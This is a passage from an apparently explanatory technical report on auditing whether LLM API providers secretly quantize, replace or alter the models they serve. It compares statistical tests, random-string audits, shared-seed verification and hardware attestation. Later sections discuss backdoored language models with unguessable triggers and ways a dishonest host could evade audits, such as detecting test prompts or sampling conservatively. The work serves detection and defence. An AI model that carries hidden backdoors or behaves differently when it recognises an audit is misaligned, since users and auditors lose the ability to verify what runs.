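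Zhu and colleagues measured how often the rank test raised an alarm as the share of requests sent to a substitute rose from 0 to 100%, and averaged the results. With 100 API requests per audit, the rank test averaged 39% to 64% on 4-bit copies of three models, and MMD averaged 21% to 63%. Both tests did poorly on 8-bit copies, averaging at most 16%. The rank test detected hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safeguards much more easily, averaging at least 86%.

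On live services, both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials. On Hugging Face's inference service, MMD flagged Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The results differed because each answer was missing a space at the start, which moved every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%. The rank test flagged the same weights on a different Nvidia chip in 6% to 9% of trials, and MMD flagged them in 8% to 14%, above the 5% target for both tests.

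### When a temperature looks like another model

Both methods assume that the API and the reference use the same decoding settings, so a hidden change of temperature can trigger an alarm. In the 60/30/10 example, halving the temperature gives an MMD of 0.05, 2.5 times the value for the tampered 50/30/20 model. In the rank test, "Yes" answers should fill the lowest 60% of the percentiles, but at half the temperature 78% of the API's answers fall there.

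The results for Perplexity show how this could mislead an auditor. Gao and colleagues note that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B seemed to give less varied answers than the reference. In their example, three Perplexity continuations of one passage all named the same publisher and year, while the three from the reference all differed. The MMD between Perplexity's version and the reference was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Gao and colleagues had requested temperature 1, but a host that ignored the request and sampled at a lower temperature would produce this pattern with the original weights. Other changes could also produce it, and the test cannot tell which one occurred.

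Zhu and colleagues tried their test on answers generated at other temperatures and top-p values, and it detected these changes better than MMD did. They call this sensitivity desirable, because a customer who sets the temperature wants to know if the host ignores it. Their theoretical analysis also covers temperature, although they present it as an analysis of attacks. They assume that the probability of the $k$-th most likely token is proportional to $k^{-s}$, and study an attack that slightly changes $s$. A temperature change raises every probability to the power β, which turns $k^{-s}$ into $k^{-\beta s}$, so under their assumption this attack is exactly a change of temperature. If $s$ is 1.5, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.9 raises $s$ to 1.67.

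They wrongly claim that a number of answers proportional to $s^5$ is enough to detect this attack when $s$ is large. At $s = 30$, a token other than the top one appears about once in a billion draws, so $30^5$ draws, or 24 million, would usually contain only the top token both before and after the change. The number needed grows exponentially with $s$. The error comes from applying an approximation for low-ranked tokens to every token.

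Benchmark scores are ambiguous in the same way. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 can change a benchmark score by as much as 10%. Partial replacement can easily change the score by less. If a host sends a tenth of requests to a model that scores 20 points lower, the overall score falls by only 2 points. Two runs of the original model would typically differ by about that much by chance on a 1,000-question test if it answers 70% of the questions correctly. Cai and colleagues, whose comparison of providers appeared earlier, also showed that a dishonest host can evade benchmark tests.

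### Fitting the temperature before looking for strange answers

*API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit meant to detect hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. A change of temperature affects every answer a little, while partial replacement adds a few answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to produce at any reasonable temperature. The audit therefore fits one temperature to all the answers and counts those that are still unlikely at that temperature.

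The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, but makes only one API request per prompt. For each returned answer, the auditor runs the model over the text and calculates the probability it would have given to each token at temperature $T$. The token's surprisal, $s_t(T)$, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Its expected value is the entropy, $H_t(T)$, and its variance is $\sigma_t^2(T)$. The answer's score is the total excess surprisal divided by its standard deviation:

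$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

If the model generated the answer at temperature $T$, the score should be near zero. For a long enough answer, it should roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, each drawn from three options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Each token's surprisal has a mean (the entropy) of 0.90 and a variance of 0.315, so the standard deviation of the total surprisal is about 3.1. One token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a surprisal of 11.5, which adds about 3.5 to the score. In a 400-token answer, the same token would add less than 1, so a long answer has to contain several such tokens to stand out.

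Scoring answers at the wrong temperature can hide this evidence. If the host samples at temperature 0.5 and the auditor calculates the scores at temperature 1, the 30-token answers will score about −2.1 on average because they contain too many likely tokens. An answer with the rare token would then score only about 1.4. If the host samples at a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, its honest answers will look too surprising.

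API-TAIL tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to nearly zero. It then counts the answers that score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, 200 honest answers would contain more than one such score only about 3% of the time. Real scores fit the curve less closely, and penalties or system prompts distort them further, so the auditor has to find the threshold by experiment.

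The auditor runs the genuine model locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations. These include different temperatures, top-p and top-k limits, penalties on repeated words, a default system prompt, and several numerical precisions. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 audits and finds the count that honest answers exceed at most 5% of the time. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold. Like RESF's test, this one has a composite null hypothesis, but it covers settings that no temperature can reproduce.

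### Why maximum likelihood does worse

API-TAIL gives every answer's score the same weight when fitting the temperature. Maximum likelihood, which RESF uses to fit β, could also be used here, but it would give more weight to long and varied answers. It picks the temperature at which the total excess surprisal is zero, and an answer's excess surprisal is its score multiplied by its standard deviation. An answer with a variance of 100 would therefore count more than three times as much as one with a variance of 9.

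If only the temperature has changed, both methods find the right value. But no temperature can fully account for a penalty on repeated words. With such a penalty, maximum likelihood fits the most varied answers and can leave the batch's average score above zero. If the audit counts extreme scores, even a small shift makes honest configurations produce more apparent anomalies, so the auditor has to set a higher threshold. On a standard bell curve, for example, 0.13% of scores are above 3, but moving the curve up by half a standard deviation raises this to 0.62%.

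The trials in *API-TAIL* support this explanation. They used the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. For short answers, the settings were temperature 0.5, no top-p limit and at most 30 tokens. For long answers, each provider used its default settings and returned up to 400 tokens. The table shows results for 200 answers, a tenth of them from the main substitute for each model.

| Trial | Threshold with API-TAIL's fit | Threshold with maximum likelihood | Power with API-TAIL's fit | Power with maximum likelihood | Power at a fixed temperature of 1 |
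|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 | 9 | 33% | 11% | 0 |
| Qwen, long | 5 | 10 | 69% | 6% | 0 |
| Gemma, short | 8 | 9 | 89% | 80% | 93% |
| Gemma, long | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The two fits gave almost the same temperature. On short Qwen answers, the average was 0.498 for both with honest traffic, and 0.567 and 0.561 when a tenth of the answers came from the substitute. API-TAIL did better because its threshold was lower. The substitute's answers also raised the fitted temperatures, so correcting for temperature removes some of the evidence of replacement.

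### Honest providers and substitutes

The main purpose of this design is to avoid accusing honest hosts, so its designers tested it on 26 commercial endpoints, 17 for Qwen and nine for Gemma. They assumed these endpoints were honest because neither their documentation nor a short test of the temperature setting suggested otherwise. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. That is below the 10% limit they had set but above the 5% that the threshold is meant to guarantee, so the 16 to 19 configurations evidently do not cover everything that honest providers do.

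Leaving out the penalty settings had a much larger effect. On short answers, it raised the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint from 3.5% to 26.9%. An earlier study by the same group had found that this endpoint penalises words that have already appeared, so an auditor who didn't know about the penalty could have accused the developer of replacing its own model.

To measure power, the designers mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they generated locally from the advertised model. The table gives the detection rates when a tenth of 200 answers came from the substitute.

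| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third-party provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
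| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases. About 20 of the 200 answers came from the substitute, and on short Qwen answers at least eight of the 200 had to score above 3 to raise an alarm. The audit therefore works well when the substitute's answers often contain tokens that the advertised model would hardly ever choose, and an older version of the same model produces fewer such tokens.

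The zero in the second row is harder to explain. The audit detected the same older model 69% of the time when it came from another provider, but at most 7% of the time when it came from its developer, even with 400 answers and a quarter of them replaced. The paper does not give a reason. The two providers' versions were about equally detectable on short answers, for which the auditor fixed the sampling settings, so a difference in default settings is a likely cause. A low temperature or a strict top-p limit would remove many of the rare tokens the audit looks for. If this is the cause, a dishonest host could hide a substitute by sampling its answers more conservatively.

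The audit also needs the full list of probabilities from a local copy. With only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is as many as some APIs report, its power on long Qwen answers fell from 69% to 8%. Each audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU.

### What the zero scores of the older tests mean

*API-TAIL* also reports that the tests of Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues had zero power against the main substitutes on short answers. *API-TAIL* had adapted both tests and raised their thresholds until every honest configuration passed. Thresholds high enough to allow for every honest temperature were too high to detect a substitute model that supplied a tenth of the answers. In a separate trial on Qwen, a version of Model Equality Testing closer to the original also had zero power, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of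 the answers.

This does not show that comparing samples is a bad approach. API-TAIL's power dropped to zero in three of its four trials when the temperature was fixed at 1 instead of fitted, so fitting the temperature could account for much of its advantage. On short Gemma answers, it kept its power without the fit, so the scoring method must have helped too. The comparison does not include a version of either older test that first estimates the host's temperature and then generates local answers at that temperature.

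The rule Gao and colleagues used to accept two precisions could also handle unknown settings. An auditor could compare the API with references at ten temperatures and raise an alarm only if the test found a difference from every one. If an honest host used one of those temperatures, it would match that reference, so the false-alarm rate would stay within its limit. The extra answers would come from the local copy, so the API bill would not rise. The test would lose some power, though, because a substitute would have to differ from all ten references to be detected.

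### Audits that use random strings

IRIS, the audit of Zhang and colleagues, handles temperature by asking questions on which small temperature changes are hard to detect. It asks for short random strings, such as 16 coin flips or eight digits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. Before the audit, the auditor collects strings from a trusted endpoint for the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier on 179 features, such as symbol frequencies and the lengths of runs of the same symbol. The classifier then scores each string from the suspect endpoint by how unlike the advertised model's output it looks. Unlike API-TAIL, IRIS does not require the model's weights, so an auditor can use it on closed models.

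IRIS detects full replacement by averaging the scores, and partial replacement by counting the strings that score above a threshold, much as API-TAIL does with answers. Across 17 commercial models, with 30% of requests going to a substitute, IRIS detected the replacement 85% of the time using 80 queries, with an average false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Its estimate of the share of diverted requests was typically within 4 percentage points of the true share.

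These averages leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart. Many of these pairs were close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3. The audit was at least 95% reliable for 64% of the remaining pairs, or about half of all pairs. IRIS also calculates in advance how many queries it needs. In a check aimed at 90% power, only 18% of the pairs for which it could set a budget reached that target. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to calibrating each pair on only about 33 responses.

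They exclude temperature and reasoning effort from the audit because, they argue, a host makes no extra profit by changing these settings when customers pay by the token. This does not hold for flat-rate subscriptions, where shorter reasoning saves the host money. In their trials, the audit estimated that 4% of requests had gone elsewhere when only the temperature had changed, compared with 53% when the base model had changed. It could not reliably distinguish Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.9 from the same model at 1.0 within 256 queries.

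IRIS can still flag hosts that serve the advertised model. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open-weight model, they could tell the two apart in 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. Such a comparison shows that two providers differ, but not which of them, if either, serves the original weights.

FLIPS also uses random strings, but it aims to identify the settings as well as the model. Richardeau and colleagues designed it for regulators who have tested a model under one system prompt and temperature and want to know whether the public is using the same configuration. Each query asks for a long random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". The method converts the sequence into zeros and ones and measures it with tests that the US standards agency NIST developed for random-number generators. A classifier then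 picks the closest match among the known configurations.

The trial covered 237 configurations of 25 models, with four temperatures, four system prompts, two levels of quantization, and some copies edited to remove refusals. With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the exact configuration 77% of the time. Its accuracy was about 98% at temperature 0.4 and 72% at 1.0. It rarely got the base model or the temperature wrong. Its most common errors were mistaking one system prompt or quantization level for another.

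Random strings can therefore reveal temperature quite well, even though IRIS is largely insensitive to it. IRIS trains its classifier to separate models and uses strings of at most 16 symbols in its main tests. FLIPS uses sequences of at least 100 symbols and trains its classifier on examples at each of the four temperatures, spaced 0.2 apart. An audit's tolerance for temperature changes thus depends on what its designers trained the classifier to distinguish.

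FLIPS is much weaker on configurations it has not seen before, which include any new act of tampering. When a tenth of the configurations were new, it flagged 41% of their samples as unfamiliar, and only 23% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly 15% of samples from known configurations. In 91% of cases, the known configuration it ranked closest to a new one differed from it in just one respect, such as the system prompt.

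### What each audit counts as a change

Leshin and colleagues use the broadest definition. Their Stability Monitor, presented at a conference on AI agents in May 2026, treats any lasting change in an endpoint's answers as instability, whether it comes from the weights, the hardware, the system prompt or the sampling settings. It repeats its prompts every few hours. According to the published version, it converts the first token of each answer into a vector and compares the vectors with those from a baseline.

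In tests on a local server, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, new inference software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect. A temperature change this small is therefore unlikely to trigger this monitor right away, but it will eventually do so if a customer monitors an endpoint for days. In November 2025, almost every check of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. DeepInfra could have been changing the model's weights, but repeatedly switching between servers with different software would look similar.

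| Audit | A different temperature | Quantized weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Counts as a change | Count as a change below 16 bits |
| Zhu and colleagues | Counts as a change | Count as a change |
| *API-TAIL* | Allowed, after fitting | Allowed, down to 4 bits |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outside the audit's scope | Can raise an alarm |
| Richardeau and colleagues | A different configuration | A different configuration |
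| Leshin and colleagues | Counts as instability | Count as instability |

Most of these definitions are too broad for an auditor who wants to know whether the weights have changed. API-TAIL's is too narrow, because it counts 4-bit weights as an honest configuration and so allows one kind of weight tampering by design. On short answers, it flagged endpoints that declared 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. On long answers, it never flagged the three such endpoints for Qwen, but it flagged the five for Gemma in 2% to 53% of audits. Four of those five also ignored the temperature setting, and one of the four added its own system prompt, so the 4-bit weights may have had little to do with the flags.

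API-TAIL might still detect 4-bit weights poorly even if they were removed from the honest configurations, because quantization tends to change every answer slightly and the fitted temperature can absorb part of such a change. The audit also flags some hosts that may not have changed the weights. It flagged one Qwen provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

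## What sampled outputs cannot show, and what provider cooperation adds

An auditor sees only an endpoint's answers to the prompts sent to it. If someone has changed the weights so that the model misbehaves on one secret phrase and almost nowhere else, an audit that never sends the phrase will find nothing. If the phrase is three tokens drawn at random from Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, and a million different guesses would have about a one in two billion chance of including it.

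### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, against some backdoors, no efficient search does better than guessing. For any method of training a classifier, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version that no efficient auditor can tell from an ordinary one by sending queries. "Efficient" means that the auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key. Even an auditor who has the original model cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. The attacker can use the key to alter any input slightly and change the classifier's answer.

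The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem is about classifiers, but it probably carries over to language models, since a prompt is long enough to hold a secret and random sampling only makes differences harder to see.

An auditor who can inspect the model itself may still notice this backdoor. For two simple kinds of network, though, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that even a full inspection of the weights cannot reveal, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. But an owner who kept the original file can detect any change by comparing the two files.

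Poisoned training data cannot give a backdoor this kind of cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked for the attacker. But an auditor limited to queries has no labelled examples of the trigger, and even a fixed three-token phrase, which is simple to install by poisoning, is far too hard to guess.

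ESF and RESF nevertheless detected most of their test backdoors with several prompts. The owner makes the fingerprint prompts from the intact model, so they do not depend on any trigger. The prompts work because fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so it also shifts many answers unrelated to the backdoor. The detection rates given earlier support this explanation, because both methods caught ordinary fine-tuning about as often as backdoors trained into the same weights.

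Tests on sampled outputs would probably miss a backdoor whose designer kept the model's other answers the same. Bai and colleagues showed this on a small scale. They fine-tuned a model to preserve its answers to leaked test prompts, and testing with those prompts then detected nothing. The backdoors in the theorem are the extreme case, in which the model preserves its answer to every prompt an auditor could find.

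### When only some requests reach another model

A host can also run the advertised model for most requests and send the rest to another model. If it diverts each request independently with probability $f$, the chance that $n$ queries all reach the advertised model is $(1-f)^n$.

| Queries | Chance of never meeting the other model if it gets 10% of requests | If it gets 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
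| 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% |

If a provider diverts 10% of requests at random to another model, an auditor needs 29 queries for a 95% chance of reaching that model at least once. If it diverts 1%, the auditor needs 299. No audit can do better than this, because answers from the advertised model contain no evidence about the other one, and the choice of prompt doesn't affect which requests are diverted. If a quantized copy answers every request, however, each answer contains a little evidence, and the auditor can get more from each query by choosing more sensitive prompts.

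The auditor also has to recognise the substitute model's answers. Zhang and colleagues call an answer a tell if it is very unusual for the advertised model. If a fraction $f$ of queries is diverted to the substitute and a fraction $q$ of its answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one tell in $n$ queries is $1-(1-fq)^n$. When $q$ is 30%, a 95% chance of seeing a tell takes 99 queries if 10% are diverted and 998 if 1% are. The advertised model will occasionally produce tells too. To keep false alarms below 5% over 99 queries, it must produce them no more than about once in 2,000 answers.

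Tests that average over all the answers lose most of this evidence. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from the original, and applied Model Equality Testing to the mixture. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The formula fails if the host does not route each request independently, as with Anthropic's "sticky" routing fault. If a host diverts 10% of accounts, an auditor with one account has a 90% chance of never reaching the other model, however many queries they send. They would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance of reaching it. A host might also divert requests only when its servers are busy, so the auditor should spread queries over different times of day.

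A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the intact model and give everyone else the altered one. Secret prompts make this harder because the provider cannot prepare for them. Varied prompts limit the damage if some leak, and avoid repetition that could reveal an audit. Natural prompts are harder to recognise as tests but, as described earlier, less sensitive to tampering.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

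An alarm does not prove that the weights changed, as Anthropic's sampler fault showed, but further observations can make some explanations much more likely than others:

| Observation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One temperature fits the answers to every prompt | A temperature change (or a rescaled final layer, which looks identical) |
| Words that have already appeared become less likely | A repetition penalty |
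| Identical requests sometimes pass and sometimes fail | Partial routing, or a fault on some servers |
| A different system prompt or chat template, tried on a local copy, reproduces the answers | Changed instructions or formatting |
| The original weights reproduce the answers on a different chip or inference engine | Hardware or software |
| A quantized local copy reproduces the answers | Quantization |
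| The answers closely match another known model | Replacement |

Several of these checks require access to the weights. An auditor without that access can still compare providers of the same model, repeat the test at different times, and ask the host what it changed.

Karvonen and colleagues audited five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B by sending each one 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and scoring the answers against a trusted 16-bit copy. They had already scored local copies with 8-bit weights, 4-bit weights and an 8-bit key-value cache (stored intermediate results reused for later tokens). Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit copy and the copy with the 8-bit cache, which is consistent with the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow scored close to the copy with 8-bit weights, as expected from its description.

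Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the trusted copy. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to be using an older chat template (the fixed text that surrounds a user's message) with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference, but they did not separate it from other causes. Scoring the same answers again with the older template would have tested this directly. If the scores had dropped to the normal range, there would have been no reason to suspect the weights.

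When replacement seems likely, an auditor can try to identify the substitute. IRIS, the random-string audit, compares the suspicious answers with those of models it has already sampled. Across 17 commercial models, it identified the correct model 68% of the time from a single answer and 98% from 32 answers. In audits of partial replacement, it does not identify a substitute if no known model fits well enough.

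### Token probabilities and shared random seeds

Log Probability Tracking showed that audits are much cheaper when the provider returns token probabilities. Cai and colleagues compared these probabilities with those from a trusted copy of the model and consider this the strongest software method they tested, but they found that identical weights gave slightly different values on different chips and inference engines. A provider can also evade detection by returning genuine probabilities only when it suspects a test.

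Another option is to remove most of the randomness from sampling. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al.) does this with a shared seed, a number that determines every random choice the software makes. To draw a token, most inference engines add a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so the engine picks each token with its softmax probability.

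The auditor sends a request with a known seed and runs the returned text through a trusted copy of the model. This takes a single pass, which is faster than generating the text again. The auditor then adds the same random numbers to the copy's logits to find the token that the copy would have picked at each position. If the copy picks token $a$ and the provider returned token $b$, the score for that position is

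$$\delta = (z_a + T g_a) - (z_b + T g_b)$$

where $z$ is the copy's logit, $g$ the random number and $T$ the agreed temperature. The score is zero when the tokens match. The auditor caps very large scores, then averages and compares them as in the temperature-zero version described earlier.

In the running example, the logits of "Yes", "Sure" and "No" are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives random numbers of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4. Adding these to the logits gives 1.99, 2.60 and 0.40, so an honest server should answer "Sure". An answer of "Yes" would score 0.61, the gap between its total and that of "Sure", and rounding would normally cause a much smaller gap. A checker without the seed would find "Yes" the least surprising answer, because it has the highest logit.

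Knowing the seed reduces the number of answers needed. With the same random numbers, the intact 60/30/10 model and the altered 50/30/20 model pick different tokens in about 13% of draws. If honest servers mismatch in 2% of draws because of rounding, the mismatch count favours "changed" by twenty to one after about 22 answers on average, compared with 63 without the seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models. The table shows the results for the hardest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest servers that used different chips and different numbers of chips. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by a stricter version that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. On both measures, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

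| Deviation | 300 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 / 0.977 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 0.922 / 0.587 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 / 0.498 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

The method therefore detected 4-bit weights easily but was no better than guessing at the small temperature change when false alarms had to be rare. The formula explains why. A server at temperature 1.1 returns token $b$ only if $z_b + 1.1g_b$ is at least $z_a + 1.1g_a$. Rearranging gives

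$$\delta \le 0.1\,(g_b - g_a)$$

so each mismatch scores at most a tenth of the difference between two random numbers. Leaving out tokens that the copy's top-p or top-k limits would have removed, 99.9% of scores at the wrong temperature were no higher than 0.21. For honest servers that split the model across four chips, the corresponding figure was above 0.7. The wrong temperature thus caused smaller deviations than honest differences in hardware. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

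*DiFR* treats both a wrong temperature and a change of weights as departures from the agreed settings, so an alarm does not distinguish them. With the seed, however, the auditor can score the same answers again at other temperatures. This does not require rerunning the model, because the copy's logits do not depend on temperature. If the mismatches fall to the normal level at one of these temperatures, temperature explains the alarm. If they stay high at every temperature, something else has changed.

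A shared seed also makes it harder to hide altered weights by changing the temperature. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits raised the average surprisal of its tokens from 0.50 to 0.56. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the quantized model's temperature to cancel this rise. A test based on average surprisal then did little better than guessing, while the seed-based test still worked. But their table gives the cooler model an average of 0.46, noticeably below the original 0.50, and their scoring rule doesn't count deviations in that direction. A test that counted deviations in both directions might have detected the change. However, a host that chose the temperature more carefully could match the original average, which would leave no difference for such a test to detect.

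Different software can look like tampering even with a shared seed. When the Hugging Face library ran the original Qwen3-30B-A3B weights, 1% of the scores were above 2.26. When the usual engine ran 4-bit weights, 1% were above 1.35. Both figures exclude tokens that the copy's limits would have removed, which were more common with the 4-bit weights (1.1% against 0.2%). Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main results for this model and left users to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

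With more cooperation from the provider, an auditor can check the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before sampling. In Activation-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider sends a compressed copy of these activations with the text. The method detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens, with an AUROC of 0.9997. Activations distinguish a change of weights from a change of temperature well, because temperature is applied only after they are computed. The provider also has to run the genuine model to produce them, so using a cheaper one no longer saves money. But the activations do not prove that the genuine model wrote the text, since the provider could generate it some other way and then run it through that model.

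Both versions require the weights, so customers cannot run either on a closed model, but a developer can run them to check a company that hosts its model. The seed-based version also requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. No seed is needed at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at that setting. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model checks them.

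### Proofs and attested hardware

In principle, a provider can prove mathematically that it ran a particular model, but such proofs are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Hardware attestation is much faster but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the provider's other software cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a report identifying the software and weights loaded there, usually by their hashes (short codes that change if the data does). The user checks the report against published values. By 2025, Nvidia offered this protection on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

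Cai and colleagues measured the cost that year by running Llama 3 8B on one H100 chip with and without protection:

| | One request at a time | 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 71 ms instead of 65 | 79 ms instead of 68 |
| Tokens per second | 99 instead of 117 | 943 instead of 971 |

Throughput fell by 15% for a single request but by less than 3% for 64 requests at once, and commercial hosts normally serve many at once. In 2025, Cai and colleagues saw adoption by providers as the main obstacle. Users also need open serving software whose hash they can check, and a trustworthy source for the hash of the weights.

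Attestation can answer questions that sampled outputs leave open. If an attestation report covers both the weights and the sampling configuration, a new default temperature changes the configuration but not the hash of the weights. Rescaling the final layer changes that hash even if every output stays identical, and so does adding a backdoor with an unguessable trigger. But attestation would not detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer published the hash. The report also covers only the machine that produced it, so each user's encrypted connection has to end inside that machine's protected environment. Otherwise a host could show customers a valid report from one server and answer them from another.
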